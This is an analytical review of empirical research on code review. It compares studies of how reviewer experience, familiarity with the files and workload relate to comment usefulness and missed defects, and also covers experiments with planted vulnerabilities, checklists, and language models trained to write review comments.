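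Comments were slightly less useful when the author and reviewer had often reviewed code together, so Turzo and Bosu recommend rotating reviewers. This fits the finding at Microsoft that comments from reviewers on other teams were slightly more useful. Turzo and Bosu found no significant link between the number of files in a change and the usefulness score, whereas at Microsoft, comments on changes with more files were less useful.

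Turzo and Bosu used a second regression to study what the comments were about. They placed the comments in five groups: functional problems, refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does), documentation, discussion (questions, praise and talk about design) and false positives. The model estimates how each factor changes the odds of a comment belonging to another group instead of the functional one.

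Reviewers who had written more of a file made fewer discussion comments relative to functional ones. Each extra unit of the lines measure multiplied the odds of a discussion comment, relative to a functional one, by 0.45. One unit is roughly the difference between having written nothing in the file and having written as many lines as it now contains. If a newcomer to the file wrote 20 discussion comments for every 10 functional ones, the model would predict about 9 from the main contributor. Earlier reviews of the file had no significant effect on any of the groups.

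More coding experience in the project was associated with fewer false positives. With ten times as much experience, the odds of a false positive relative to a functional comment were 0.84 times as high. This result is less certain than the one on discussion, with a p-value of 0.022 compared with 0.007. The model makes 60 such estimates, so about three would pass the usual 5% test by chance alone.

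Each extra file in a change made functional comments slightly more likely relative to every other group. Turzo and Bosu point to earlier research in which changes to many files were more likely to contain defects, which would give reviewers more to find. In contrast, changes with more changed lines drew more documentation, refactoring and discussion comments relative to functional ones.

### Why the three studies disagree

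Part of the disagreement could come from comparing one factor at a time. *Leveraging Reviewer Experience in Code Review Comment Generation* measured how closely reviewers' experience in a folder correlates with their experience in the whole project, using 519 GitHub projects. The correlation between a reviewer's share of all commits in the project and their share in the folder under review was 0.58, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. For shares of earlier reviews, it was 0.67. Bosu and colleagues may therefore have attributed some of the benefit of project experience to file familiarity.

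That can't be the whole explanation. Rahman and colleagues also looked at one factor at a time and found hardly any benefit from knowing the file. Besides, the effect of project experience in Nova is far too small to produce a gap of more than 30 points.

Regression has the opposite weakness, because when two kinds of experience usually occur together, a model can separate them only by using the few reviewers who have one without the other. Turzo and Bosu used a cutoff of 0.7 to remove the most strongly correlated measures, but weaker correlations remained. Such correlations normally make estimates less precise, but the interval for earlier reviews of the file is narrow. A gap as large as Microsoft's would be about 1.2 points on the Nova scale, while the upper end of the interval is less than 0.1 for a tenfold increase in earlier reviews. If each additional review had helped much, the model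 would very probably have detected it.

The Nova regression could still have missed a benefit that comes with the very first reviews, if few of the reviewers were new to the files. Turzo and Bosu don't report how many were. First-time reviewers wrote 14% of the comments in the RevHelper data. At Microsoft they wrote at most about one in six, since a larger share would have pulled the overall usefulness density below 65.5%. If newcomers were even rarer in Nova, the regression mostly compared reviewers with many earlier reviews to those with very many, and usefulness levels off in that range at Microsoft too.

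The measure of editing has a similar problem. It is the proportion of a file that someone has written, which a single small edit barely changes, but at Microsoft the whole benefit came with the first edit. Turzo and Bosu argue that counting edits would have given much the same result because the two measures are strongly correlated. That correlation is across reviewers in general, and the measures may not agree as well when comparing reviewers who have never edited a file with those who have edited it once.

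Nova's casual contributors, who had long tenures but had contributed little code, were another kind of outsider, and their comments were less useful. Someone who has never submitted code to the project has never edited the file either, so some of the disadvantage of not knowing the file may appear in the regression as a lack of coding experience.

The different definitions of usefulness probably matter most. In the second Nova regression, people who had written more of a file wrote fewer discussion comments relative to functional ones. At Microsoft, replacing a clarifying question with a correction turns a useless comment into a useful one. In Nova, the same change may not raise the score, because a useful question scores slightly more than a useful comment about a logic error. Reviewers who know the file could therefore change the mix of comments in the same way in both places, but only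 the Microsoft measure would show it. The two measures differ in degree, since a question that led nowhere also scored 0 in Nova.

The RevHelper data offer a small check on this idea. About half of those comments contained a question, and questions were not significantly more common in the comments that led to no nearby edit. If questions explain why first-time reviewers score lower at Microsoft, the gap should be smaller at a company where questions do not lower the score, and it was. The three studies are consistent with this idea, but they differ in too many other ways to settle the matter.

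On this evidence, a generalist reviewer will probably ask more questions than someone who knows the file, and will benefit from having worked elsewhere in the project. Comment histories can't show whether the generalist also misses more faults.

### Training programs on experienced reviewers' comments

Researchers have also tested the value of experience indirectly, by training language models to write review comments and giving more weight to examples from experienced reviewers. If those examples are better, the extra weight should improve the comments the model writes.

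*Leveraging Reviewer Experience in Code Review Comment Generation* first compared human comments from reviewers at the two extremes of experience. One group had no earlier commits or reviews in the project. The other had unusually large shares of both at every level, including at least 85% of the earlier reviews and half of the commits in the folder concerned. The researchers read 88 comments from each group without knowing who had written them. The experienced reviewers gave reasons for their comments more often, by 34 percentage points, and wrote more about functional problems. The functional problems that newcomers pointed out were mostly obvious syntax errors. Because the groups differed in both local and general experience, the comparison can't show which kind mattered.

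The first attempt at training, *Improving Automated Code Reviews* (2024), simply repeated experienced reviewers' comments in the training data. A reviewer counted as experienced with at least 5% of a project's commits, 5% of its reviews, or both, depending on the version. *Leveraging Reviewer Experience in Code Review Comment Generation* replaced this cutoff with a sliding scale. During training, a model tries to predict each human comment and receives a penalty for its errors. The researchers multiplied the penalty by a weight that depends on *s*, the reviewer's share of earlier work:

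weight = *e*^(1 + *s*)

A reviewer who did none of the earlier work has a weight of about 2.7, and one who did half of it has a weight of about 4.5, so errors on the second reviewer's comments count 1.65 times as much. The researchers measured each reviewer's share of that work by commits, by reviews, by the average of the two and by the larger of the two. They calculated each measure for the whole project, for a top-level directory and for the immediate folder, which made 12 models.

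They then examined each model's comments on the same 100 code changes. The original model, trained without weights, wrote 42 comments that applied to the code, while the weighted models wrote 37 to 54. The original wrote 7 comments about functional problems, and the weighted models wrote 8 to 16. The best weighted model made 42 concrete suggestions, compared with 27 from the original.

Every weighted model therefore wrote more about functional problems than the original did, but on each of these three measures only one of the 12 was significantly better. With so many comparisons, a few significant results could be due to chance. All 12 were also trained on the same data, and the researchers compared them with a single training run of the original. If that run was unusually poor, all 12 would look better by comparison.

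The comparison between folder and project levels is more relevant to file familiarity. In three of the four versions, weights based on the immediate folder produced more comments about functional problems than weights based on the whole project, and in the fourth they produced the same number. With commits as the measure, for example, the folder weights produced 13 such comments and the project weights produced 10. This hints that local knowledge adds something to general experience, though the differences are only a few comments out of 100.

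The researchers also did not run a control that gave extra weight to newcomers' comments instead, to check whether the results got worse. *Improving Automated Code Reviews* lists a test of this kind as future work. Without one, it remains possible that the improvement came from uneven weights in general and had little to do with experience.

Later work has mostly selected or rewarded comments for what they say or do, regardless of who wrote them. *Leveraging Reward Models for Guiding Code Review Comment Generation* (2025) describes CoRAL, a system that can reward a model when its comment leads to the right code. CoRAL generates edits from the comment and compares them with the edits developers made. This is a stricter form of the later-edit test, and it gives a model little reason to ask clarifying questions. CoRAL can also reward a comment for being close in meaning to the human one.

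In *Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness*, Ben Sghaier, Weyssow and Sahraoui (2026) had a language model rate 176,613 human comments for relevance, clarity and conciseness. They kept the good comments unchanged and had the model rewrite the poor ones, with good ones as examples. This should produce clearer comments, but they can still be wrong about how the rest of the system works.

Comments that depend on knowledge of the rest of the system are a problem for all these methods. Centellas-Claros, Pakarati-Cofre and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training Data for Generating Code Review Comments*, read a random sample of 383 comments from a widely used training set, each with the code change it referred to. They judged 184 unsuitable for teaching a model to write actionable comments from the change alone. Of these, 56 were requests for clarification, and another 44 were potentially useful,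 but nobody could have written them from the changed code alone.

Centellas-Claros and colleagues argue that a model trained on such comments learns to guess. They tried to filter out unsuitable examples with two older language models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini, but a detailed description of the problem categories barely helped. They think cleaning the data isn't enough and models need to be given more of the surrounding code and discussion. Giving more weight to experienced reviewers' comments could make the guessing worse if those reviewers rely more on knowledge of the system that doesn't appear in the change.

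## Bug histories: reviewer experience, workload and the defects that pass review

To study the bugs that reviewers miss, researchers take a fixed bug, trace it back to the change that introduced it, and look up who reviewed that change. If inexperienced or overloaded reviewers approved more than their share of the faulty changes, experience or workload may affect how many bugs reviewers catch.

### Tracing a bug back to its review

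The usual tracing method is the SZZ algorithm, named after the initials of its inventors, Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller. Suppose that in March Ana adds a line to the library's reminder code that compares today's date with the due date. Ben approves it without noticing that branches store dates in local time. In April Carla gives a variable on that line a clearer name, and Elif approves her change. In May a borrower complains that reminders arrive on the wrong day, and in June Ana replaces the line with a correct one. SZZ then works as follows:

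1. It identifies Ana's June change as a fix, because the description contains the number of the bug report.
2. It compares the file before and after the fix. A replaced line shows up as one removed line and one added line. SZZ ignores the added line and treats the removed one as the location of the bug.
3. It looks up which earlier change last touched the removed line.
4. It discards that change if it came after the bug report in May. Otherwise it labels the change as bug-inducing.

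Here, step 3 leads to Carla's harmless renaming, so SZZ records Elif's review as having missed a bug and Ben's as clean. Without the renaming, SZZ would have found the right change and the right reviewer.

SZZ also fails when a fix only adds code. Suppose Ben approves a renewal link that doesn't check for other people's reservations, and Ana later adds the check. She removes no lines, so SZZ has nothing to trace. This could distort comparisons between reviewers, because noticing that a check is missing probably takes more knowledge of the system than noticing that a line is wrong. If so, SZZ misses some of the faults where experts have the greatest advantage.

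### Reviewer experience at Mozilla

*Investigating Code Review Quality* (Kononenko, Baysal and colleagues, 2015) applied SZZ to changes that Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, accepted in 2013. The data included 28,127 reviews by 469 people. In 54% of the reviews, the reviewer approved a change that SZZ labelled bug-inducing. This share hardly varied between the three largest parts of the codebase.

The 54% figure is probably much too high as an estimate of missed bugs. Mozilla's issue tracker, Bugzilla, holds feature requests as well as bug reports, and Kononenko and colleagues treated them all as bugs. If somebody replaced a correct line to add a feature, the original reviewer could be counted as having missed a bug. The researchers also checked 100 fixes by hand. SZZ had flagged 429 changes as possible causes of the bugs behind these fixes, but 39 of them (9%) had altered only formatting,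 comments or blank lines. It is harder to judge whether a change to the code itself caused a bug, so the true error rate may be higher.

More recent studies of Firefox have used Mozilla's own records of which changes caused which bugs. Su, Pradel and Chen (2026), in *RippleGUItester*, counted 12.2% of 97,347 changes as bug-inducing. They call this figure conservative because some bugs are never found or never linked to their cause. Kucera, Feitosa and colleagues (2026), in *Group versus Individual Review Requests*, found that 25.6% of 66,318 changes had caused a regression, a bug in something that used to work. The studies cover different years and exclude different changes, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the counting method clearly affects them a lot.

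A comparison between reviewers can be informative even if the total is inflated. Random labelling errors tend to make real differences look smaller. Errors that cluster in busy parts of the code, where developers soon replace almost every line, are a bigger problem because they would make the reviewers who work there look careless.

Kononenko and colleagues used linear regression to predict whether a review had missed a bug. They took logarithms of the counts, so the coefficients are hard to interpret directly. The table shows some of them converted into percentage points, assuming natural logarithms and no change in the other factors.

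| Factor | Comparison | All of Mozilla | Firefox | Firefox for Android |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | Ten times as many | +23 | +25 | +26 |
| Requests waiting for the reviewer | Nine instead of none | +4 | +9 | +10 |
| Reviews the reviewer had completed | About ten times as many | −3 | −7 | −9 |
| Developers commenting | Three instead of one | −9 | −5 | −12 |

More experienced reviewers missed fewer bugs, but the size of the change mattered far more. The models explained only 12% to 17% of the variation. In Mozilla as a whole, participation was somewhat more strongly associated with missed bugs than experience was. Changes to core infrastructure also needed a "super review" by one of 30 senior developers, which was associated with a chance of a missed bug 14 percentage points lower.

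Experience here means the number of reviews a person had completed anywhere at Mozilla, so it mixes reviewing skill with project experience. Kononenko and colleagues also counted reviews within the module concerned, which is closer to measuring file familiarity. They had to drop this count from the Mozilla-wide analysis because it overlapped too much with other factors. They kept it only for Firefox for Android, where more experience with the module was associated with slightly more missed bugs, though the overlap makes that result hard to interpret. In the Mozilla survey cited by *Leveraging Reviewer Experience in Code Review Comment Generation*, developers blamed superficial reviews on unfamiliarity with the codebase, which the regression can't confirm or refute.

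### Reviewers who had not written the code

In *Revisiting Code Ownership and its Relationship with Software Quality*, Thongtanunam, McIntosh and colleagues (2016) measured experience more locally. They studied two releases of Qt, a toolkit for building applications, and four of OpenStack, a cloud computing platform. For each module (a directory of code), they recorded who had written and who had reviewed changes in the six months before each release.

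Between 67% and 86% of the people who worked on a module had only reviewed changes to it, and they had helped review 21% to 39% of its changes. In Qt, about half of these review-only contributors were listed as core developers of the project, compared with about a fifth of the people who had written code for the module. Some review-only contributors may also have written parts of the module before the six-month period began.

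Earlier research had judged expertise by authorship alone. Bird, Nagappan and colleagues, in *Don't Touch My Code! Examining the Effects of Ownership on Software Quality*, found that the number of low-expertise developers on a component was related to failures in Windows Vista and Windows 7. They classed anyone who had written less than 5% of a component's changes as a minor contributor. Thongtanunam and colleagues kept this threshold and added an equivalent share for reviewing, with the credit for each change split equally among its reviewers:

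reviewing share = (sum of 1 ÷ number of reviewers, over the changes a person reviewed) ÷ all changes to the module

Suppose Ben wrote one of a module's 40 changes, or 2.5%, which makes him a minor author. He also reviewed 12 of the changes, each with one other person, so his reviewing share is (12 × ½) ÷ 40, or 15%, which makes him a major reviewer. In Qt, 41% to 58% of the minor authors were major reviewers, compared with 13% to 22% in OpenStack.

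Hajari, Malmir and colleagues (2023), in *Factoring Expertise, Workload, and Turnover into Code Review Recommendation*, found that counting reviews had an even larger effect. When only authors counted as knowing a file, an average of 80% of files in five open-source projects had at most one active developer who knew them. The figure fell to 33% when reviewers counted too. That lower figure depends on the assumption that anyone who has reviewed a file knows it, however quickly they read it.

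Thongtanunam and colleagues then looked for bug fixes in the two months after each release. Modules were more likely to need a fix if a larger share of their contributors had written and reviewed little code there. This share accounted for 46% and 42% of the explanatory power of the models for the two Qt releases, and for 32% in one OpenStack release. It accounted for 10% to 13% in the other three releases and wasn't significant in one of them.

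By contrast, modules with more people like Ben, who had written little but reviewed a lot, were less likely to have defects in four of the six releases. This suggests that regular reviewing can make up for not having written the code. It fits the Microsoft finding that reviewers' comments became more useful after they had reviewed a file a few times.

However, the study describes everyone who worked on a module and doesn't identify who approved the faulty change. The 5% threshold also means that the share of minor contributors partly measures how busy and crowded a module is. In a module with fewer than 20 changes, anyone who wrote even one is a major author, and in any module, at most 19 people can exceed 5%. Thongtanunam and colleagues found that this share was strongly correlated with the number of contributors, so they left the number of contributors out of the model. They could not tell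 whether the defects came from a lack of expertise or from having many people change the same code.

A replication of related research gives another reason for caution. *An Empirical Study of the Impact of Modern Code Review Practices* (McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues, 2015) linked reviewer expertise and other review measures to software quality in Qt and two other projects. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (Krutauz, Dey and colleagues, 2020) reanalysed the Qt data and added Google's Chrome browser. The influence of the review measures varied between releases and depended on which overlapping factors the researchers removed first, and models without any review measures fitted about as well.

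A module's size and earlier defects were among the most reliable predictors of later defects. Krutauz and colleagues found only indirect links between reviewing and later defects. For example, changes that nobody discussed tended to be in files that already had many defects. Thongtanunam and colleagues controlled for size and recent change but not for earlier defects, which may explain some of the risk they associate with inexperienced contributors.

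### Workload

Based on the regression for Mozilla as a whole, a reviewer with nine waiting requests would be about as likely to miss a bug as a colleague with an empty queue and a tenth of the experience. If these associations are causal, sending every change to the most experienced reviewer could lengthen that person's queue enough to cancel much of the benefit of their experience.

Kononenko and colleagues measured workload by counting a reviewer's pending requests at the time of the review. They left out requests still open at the end of 2013, because many developers had old requests they would never complete. They acknowledge that the count only approximates workload. It gives a one-line correction the same weight as a 600-line feature, and it leaves out the reviewer's own programming and meetings.

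Other researchers count completed reviews. In the five projects that Hajari and colleagues studied, the median reviewer took part in two to four reviews a month, while a reviewer at the 95th percentile took part in 25 to 51. About 20% of reviewers did 80% of the reviews. Hajari and colleagues measure this concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone does the same number of reviews and approaches 1 if one person does them all.

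Experts do most of the reviewing partly because authors ask the people who already know the files. Each review adds to an expert's record, which makes that person the obvious choice next time. Software that recommends reviewers by their past reviews of a file can strengthen this pattern. Senior Firefox developers in a focus group held by Kucera and colleagues said that requests addressed to individuals tend to overload a few knowledgeable people and keep new team members from learning the code. They added that sometimes only one person is qualified to do the review.

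Firefox also allows group review requests, which any member of a team can pick up. Kucera and colleagues found that the odds of a regression were 30% lower for changes with group requests than for those with individual requests. If 26% of changes with individual requests caused regressions, about 20% of comparable changes with group requests would. Both kinds averaged 1.16 completed reviews, so extra reviewers don't explain the difference.

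Group requests may work better because they spread the load, or because members choose changes they understand. Kucera and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, but their model did not include reviewers' queues or experience. Their result therefore supports sending requests to groups, but it does not show that shorter queues prevent bugs.

In the survey *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), most respondents reported that AI-written pull requests had increased the number of changes they had to review. As Farrag points out, the Kononenko and Thongtanunam studies covered only changes written by people, so it is uncertain whether their estimates hold for AI-written ones.

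### Risky changes go to experts

The main difficulty with all these comparisons is that reviewers don't receive similar changes. Schulte, Fraser and Herbold (2026), in *Causal Inference for the Effect of Code Coverage on Bug Introduction*, expect complex changes to attract experienced reviewers, and experienced reviewers to supervise inexperienced authors. These are assumptions in the plan for a study, not findings, but most developers would probably recognise them. An invented example shows what they can do to the statistics. Ben knows the library's system well and Carla is new to it:

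| Reviewer | Risky changes with a missed bug | Simple changes with a missed bug | All changes with a missed bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 24 of 80 (30%) | 1 of 20 (5%) | 25 of 100 (25%) |
| Carla | 8 of 20 (40%) | 8 of 80 (10%) | 16 of 100 (16%) |

Ben is the better reviewer of both kinds of change, but he misses more bugs overall because he gets most of the risky changes. A regression can correct for this only if its variables measure risk well. Line and file counts help, but a three-line change to the code that handles local time can be more dangerous than 300 lines of new help text.

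Mozilla's data show signs of the same problem. In 2013, reviews in which the reviewer had commented more were slightly more likely to have missed a bug. Commenting is unlikely to cause bugs, and Kononenko and colleagues suggest that reviewers comment more when a fix worries them. Kucera and colleagues found that the odds of a regression were 1.21 times as high for changes by Mozilla's staff as for those by volunteers. Senior developers explained that staff take on more complex work with tighter deadlines, and that reviewers examine volunteers' changes more strictly.

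If experts review the risky changes, the Mozilla regression understates the benefit of experience. It also overstates the harm of a long review queue, because the people with the longest queues are often the experts who get the hardest work. Deadlines could exaggerate that harm further by causing hasty code and long queues at the same time.

Schulte and colleagues suggest that core developers may review each other's code, which could contain fewer bugs to begin with and so make expert reviewers look better. The net bias is therefore uncertain, though sending difficult changes to experts probably hides part of their advantage. Experiments avoid this problem by giving every reviewer the same faulty code.

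## Experiments with known defects: what experience changes

Everyone in an experiment reviews the same code with known faults, so researchers can count what each reviewer missed. But experiments lose some realism, because participants typically review a short change alone in a web browser, with no author to question and no consequences for missing a fault.

### A famous fault and an obscure one

Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, studied code that accepts input without checking it, a common security fault. They wrote two versions of a Java change of about 140 lines for managing employees' holidays. One version inserts an employee number directly into a database command, so an attacker can enter part of a command instead of a number. This fault, called SQL injection, is a textbook example. The other version accepts an amount without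 checking its range, so a user can gain an unfair advantage by entering a negative amount.

Of the 146 participants, 105 had at least three years of professional experience. None knew that the experiment was about security. Of the 80 who reviewed the version with the SQL injection, 52 (65%) found it. Only 14 of the other 66 (21%) found the unchecked amount in their version. Both versions also contained an ordinary bug that appeared only in an unusual case, and 70 of the 146 missed it.

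The researchers then told everyone that the code had a vulnerability, without naming it, and asked those who had missed it to look again. This time 13 of the remaining 28 found the SQL injection, but only 7 of the remaining 52 found the unchecked amount. In the end, 81% of reviewers had found the well-known vulnerability and 32% the obscure one.

Both faults have the same remedy, and the screen showed everything a reviewer needed to spot either one. The gap most likely exists because reviewers recognise attacks they have met before but struggle to imagine new ones. Eight people who never found the unchecked amount said they had mistaken the ordinary bug for the vulnerability.

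### Telling reviewers what to look for

The warning came after a first review, so some people may have succeeded because they read the code twice. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem in *Less is More* by giving the instructions at the start and assigning them at random. Their 150 participants reviewed 160 lines of Java that register new users of a website. When a database query fails, the code writes the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also protects stored passwords with MD5, an old scrambling method that attackers can break quickly.

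One group received no special instructions. The researchers asked the other three to focus on security, and gave two of these groups a checklist as well. One checklist had 22 questions, some of them irrelevant to the change, and the other had seven, all relevant.

| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the password in the log | Found MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Focus on security | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
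| Focus on security, 22-question checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Focus on security, 7-question checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

Of the reviewers given instructions, 72% found at least one of the two faults, three times the 24% among reviewers given none. Braz and colleagues conclude that the instruction made reviewers eight times more likely to detect a vulnerability, but that figure is an odds ratio.

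The effect is still very large for a measure that takes so little effort. If reviewers missed faults independently of one another, a team would need four or five uninstructed reviewers to do as well as one who had been asked to think about security. In practice it would probably need more, because people tend to overlook a fault for the same reasons.

The effect may be smaller in everyday code review. In an experiment, a request to look for security problems is a strong hint that the code has some. Most everyday changes have none, and reviewers who see the same reminder on every change may stop noticing it. Braz and colleagues also don't report how many false alarms the instruction caused, which would matter to the developers who have to answer them.

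An instruction can only prompt reviewers to use knowledge they already have. The only uninstructed reviewer who noticed the password in the log worked at a bank that warns its staff about this mistake. Among reviewers who missed MD5, the most common explanation was a lack of knowledge or experience, even in the group that was looking for security problems. The checklists did not supply the missing knowledge. One reviewer with a checklist considered the choice of algorithm and decided that MD5 was a good one.

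While preparing the experiment, the researchers also gave the task to two security engineers, who had five and two years of security experience. Each pointed out both faults. Two people are too few to estimate a detection rate, and they knew the review was about security, but the result suggests that a specialist can do well on completely unfamiliar code.

### Years of experience

Braz and colleagues asked participants how long they had worked as developers and how long they had used Java. Neither kind of experience had a significant effect on whether participants found the vulnerabilities in either experiment.

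In the first experiment, participants who had recently reviewed code more often were more likely to find the vulnerability, with each step up the frequency scale multiplying the odds by about 2.6. There was no such effect in the second experiment. Participants who said they thought about vulnerabilities while writing code did better in the first experiment, and in the second they were more likely to find the password in the log, but not the use of MD5. However, participants in the second experiment answered that question after the researchers had shown them the faults, so those who had just found a fault may have described themselves as more careful.

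Experience may still make a difference. For the password in the log, the 95% interval for professional experience runs from about a third lower odds to about 40% higher odds for each step up the scale, so the effect over several steps could be considerable in either direction. The regressions also hold security knowledge and habits constant. If developers learn about security over the years, the coefficient for years of experience excludes the benefit of that knowledge.

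Braz and colleagues also cite an older experiment by Edmundson and colleagues, who hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and the more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones. A reviewer who mentions everything suspicious may therefore catch more faults than a cautious colleague but have a lower usefulness density.

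Working memory capacity, or how much information a person can keep in mind while working with it, may also matter. Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli (2019) measured it in reviewers for *Associating working memory capacity and code change ordering with code review performance*. A larger capacity was associated with better detection of only certain kinds of defects. They take this as support for mixed review teams, since people with average abilities can still contribute valuable reviews.

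### Checklists, guidance and the order of files

Researchers tested checklists in experiments on formal inspections long before modern code review, with conflicting results. Among the studies that Braz and colleagues summarise, Oladele and Adedayo found that undergraduates with a checklist detected more problems and raised half as many false alarms. Akinola and Osofisan, who also tested students, found no significant difference. Neither did Porter and colleagues or Lanubile and Visaggio, whose participants inspected software requirements documents instead of code.

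None of these results shows whether checklists help novices most. Braz and colleagues adjusted for experience when they compared the groups, but did not test whether the checklists worked better for less experienced people. Novices might benefit most because a checklist lists things that an expert would check anyway.

The Horizons magazine article *Checklists make for better software* describes an experiment whose participants were mostly new to reviewing. Pavlína Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues hired 70 Java developers from an outsourcing company in India and kept the data from 67. Each developer reviewed three changes to jEdit, an open-source text editor. The first change was small and had three defects, while the other two had nine and ten. Some developers reviewed as they liked, some had a checklist, and some had a tool that led them through the code and showed each checklist question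 where it applied.

Most of the developers found few of the defects. On the two large changes, they also answered fewer than half of the questions about what the code did, so many were looking for defects in code they had not understood. Conditions were also poor, since 39 of them had already worked more than eight hours that day. Wurzel Gonçalves told Horizons that step-by-step guidance did not make reviewers more efficient on complex changes, because it kept them from following their own approach. A simple checklist worked better on those changes. She did not assume the same would be true for experienced reviewers.

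Reviewers' attention also depends on a file's position in the change. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) reports that in an experiment by Fregnan and colleagues with 106 participants, a bug in the first file was 64% more likely to be found than one in the last. Review tools usually list files alphabetically, so a file's name can affect how carefully people read it.

Rahman, Codabux and Roy looked for the same pattern in 330,343 pull requests from 182 GitHub projects. The share of files that later needed a bug fix rose from 56.7% for those listed first to 61.5% for those listed thirtieth, a much smaller difference than in the experiment. But more than half of the files later needed a fix, so the measure probably records a lot besides faults a reviewer could have caught.

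Reviewers may be harder to distract than this suggests. *First Come First Served* (Fregnan and colleagues, 2022) describes another experiment, in which participants could see an existing comment about one bug. The comment didn't lead them to search for similar bugs and overlook others. Changing the order of work can also help. In an experiment that Davila and Nunes summarise, reviewers who read the tests before the code they test found more defects in the tests and the same proportion of defects in the rest of the code.

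### Complex code and AI labels

A reviewer on GitHub can attach a replacement for a few lines of code to a comment, and others can accept it with one click. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) asked 385 developers to review a change and decide whether to accept such a replacement. Some saw simple code and others complex code. The researchers also varied whether the replacement was labelled as written by a person or an AI, and took into account whether it was correct.

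Developers accepted wrong replacements more often when the code was complex. The researchers had expected this, because people who find code hard to follow may rely on the answer they are given. The label had no statistically supported effect on their decisions, and there was no sign that it changed the effect of complexity.

This result concerns only the label. If AI systems make mistakes that look more plausible than human ones, reviewers could miss more of them regardless of the label, and the experiment was not designed to detect that. A lack of statistical support also doesn't prove that labels never matter. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes two smaller experiments that did find effects. In one, by Huang and colleagues, 37 students accepted changes slightly less often when the changes were labeled as machine-generated, though the machine was an automatic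 repair tool from before modern language models. In the other, by Tang and colleagues, 28 students reviewed code, and those who knew a language model had written it put more effort into some kinds of checking and did better on some measures.

In surveys, by contrast, most developers say they trust AI-written changes less. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, experienced and newer reviewers were about equally reluctant to accept such changes without further explanation. Singh and colleagues' experiment is the better guide to what reviewers do when they see a label, because it measured decisions. For a generalist reviewer, the effect of complexity is probably the more worrying result, because the same code is likely to seem more complex to someone who has never worked on it.

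### The missing experiment on familiarity

Nearly everyone in these experiments was a generalist reviewer. Braz and colleagues wrote new code for both of their experiments so that no participant would have the advantage of knowing it. Their detection rates therefore apply to competent reviewers who are new to the code. The rates ranged from 3% for the password in the log, when reviewers had no instructions, to 81% for SQL injection, when reviewers had been warned, so a single figure for how well generalists review would mean very little.

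None of these experiments assigned some reviewers to code they knew and others to code they didn't. The jEdit experiment came closest, because it used a real program and recorded participants' earlier experience with it. Five participants had used jEdit and six had contributed to its code. Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues found no significant relationship between this experience and performance, but with so few people they could have detected only a very large one. The six contributors also may not have worked on the files under review.

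The choice of faults also favours reviewers who don't know the system. Braz and colleagues made sure that participants could detect each vulnerability from the visible code alone, which is fair to them but excludes the faults where familiarity should help most. In the invented library system, only someone who knows how the branches store dates could spot Ana's time-zone mistake. An experiment that planted only self-contained faults might show no difference between Ben, who knows the system, and a capable stranger, even if Ben would catch far more faults at work.

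A fair test of familiarity would randomly assign developers to work on one of two systems for a few weeks, then have all of them review faulty changes to both. Everyone would be familiar with one system and new to the other, so differences in general ability would cancel out. Some of the faults would have to depend on code outside the change. This would take far more time and effort than an hour-long experiment in a web browser, which may be why researchers have preferred to remove familiarity instead of studying it.

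Researchers can more easily test whether a tool can supply some of what a familiar colleague would remember. For *Studying the Impact of Risk Assessment Analytics on Risk Awareness*, Yu, Cogo and colleagues (2024) built Gherald, which shows reviewers how much a change's author has contributed to the project and to the changed files, and how many earlier changes and bugs each file and function has had. A reviewer about to approve a ten-line fix at a glance might read it more carefully after learning that its author is new to the file and that the file has had many bugs.

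In an experiment with 48 participants, those who had Gherald judged the riskiness of changes better and found more of the known defects. They also tended to find them faster, but that difference was not significant. Yu and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which check for an effect in only one direction and make significance easier to reach, so the result needs confirmation.

Gherald can warn a reviewer that a file has caused trouble before, but the reviewer still has to work out why. Gyawali, Hayatpur and Polikarpova (2026), in *CG-Diff*, tried to make that easier by grouping changed functions by which ones call which, instead of by file. They examined 110 calls where a reviewer had to read the called function to understand the code that used it. In 58 of them, the called function was in a different file. Seven developers navigated the changes more directly with the new view than with GitHub's.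 The researchers did not measure whether the developers also caught more bugs.

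## Interviews and review discussions: what reviewers need to know and what confuses them

To learn what reviewers struggle with during a review, researchers have watched developers at work, asked them questions and read old discussions. Comment histories and experiments record only what reviewers wrote or found. In the best-known study of this kind, *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird (2013) watched 17 Microsoft employees from 16 product teams review a change they had just received, then interviewed them. They also sorted 570 review comments by topic and surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers.

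Bacchelli and Bird had not planned to ask about understanding, but it came up in the interviews more clearly than any other difficulty. One senior developer said the hardest part of a review was "understanding the reason of the change". Interviewees also complained about lack of time, but the researchers could always trace this back to difficulty with understanding. One tester said understanding the code took up most of the time.

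### Reviewing files you know and files you don't

Reviewers who knew the changed files well often skipped the author's description and went straight to the code. Others started with the description. They took noticeably longer to write their first comment, and in some of their comments they asked why the change was needed.

In the survey, 91% of programmers said unfamiliar files take longer to review. Reviewers first have to learn what the files are for and which rules the code relies on, so even a small change can require reading a lot of other code. 82% said that reviewers who know the files point out more subtle defects, offer more design ideas, and comment less on naming and style. One respondent said that even after a long time with unknown code, "understanding isn't very deep".

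The survey didn't check these beliefs about reviews against real comments, but they fit one result from the Nova project, where people who had written more of a file left fewer discussion comments relative to comments on functional problems.

Bacchelli and Bird also think poor understanding explains why reviews find fewer defects than people expect. Among programmers, 44% said finding defects was their top reason for reviewing, but only 14% of the 570 comments were about defects, and most of those concerned simple logic errors. Comments about understanding were the second most common type, after suggestions for tidying the code. Programmers said finding defects requires more understanding than any other goal of review. Some interviewees admitted that they only look for obvious bugs in code outside their own area.

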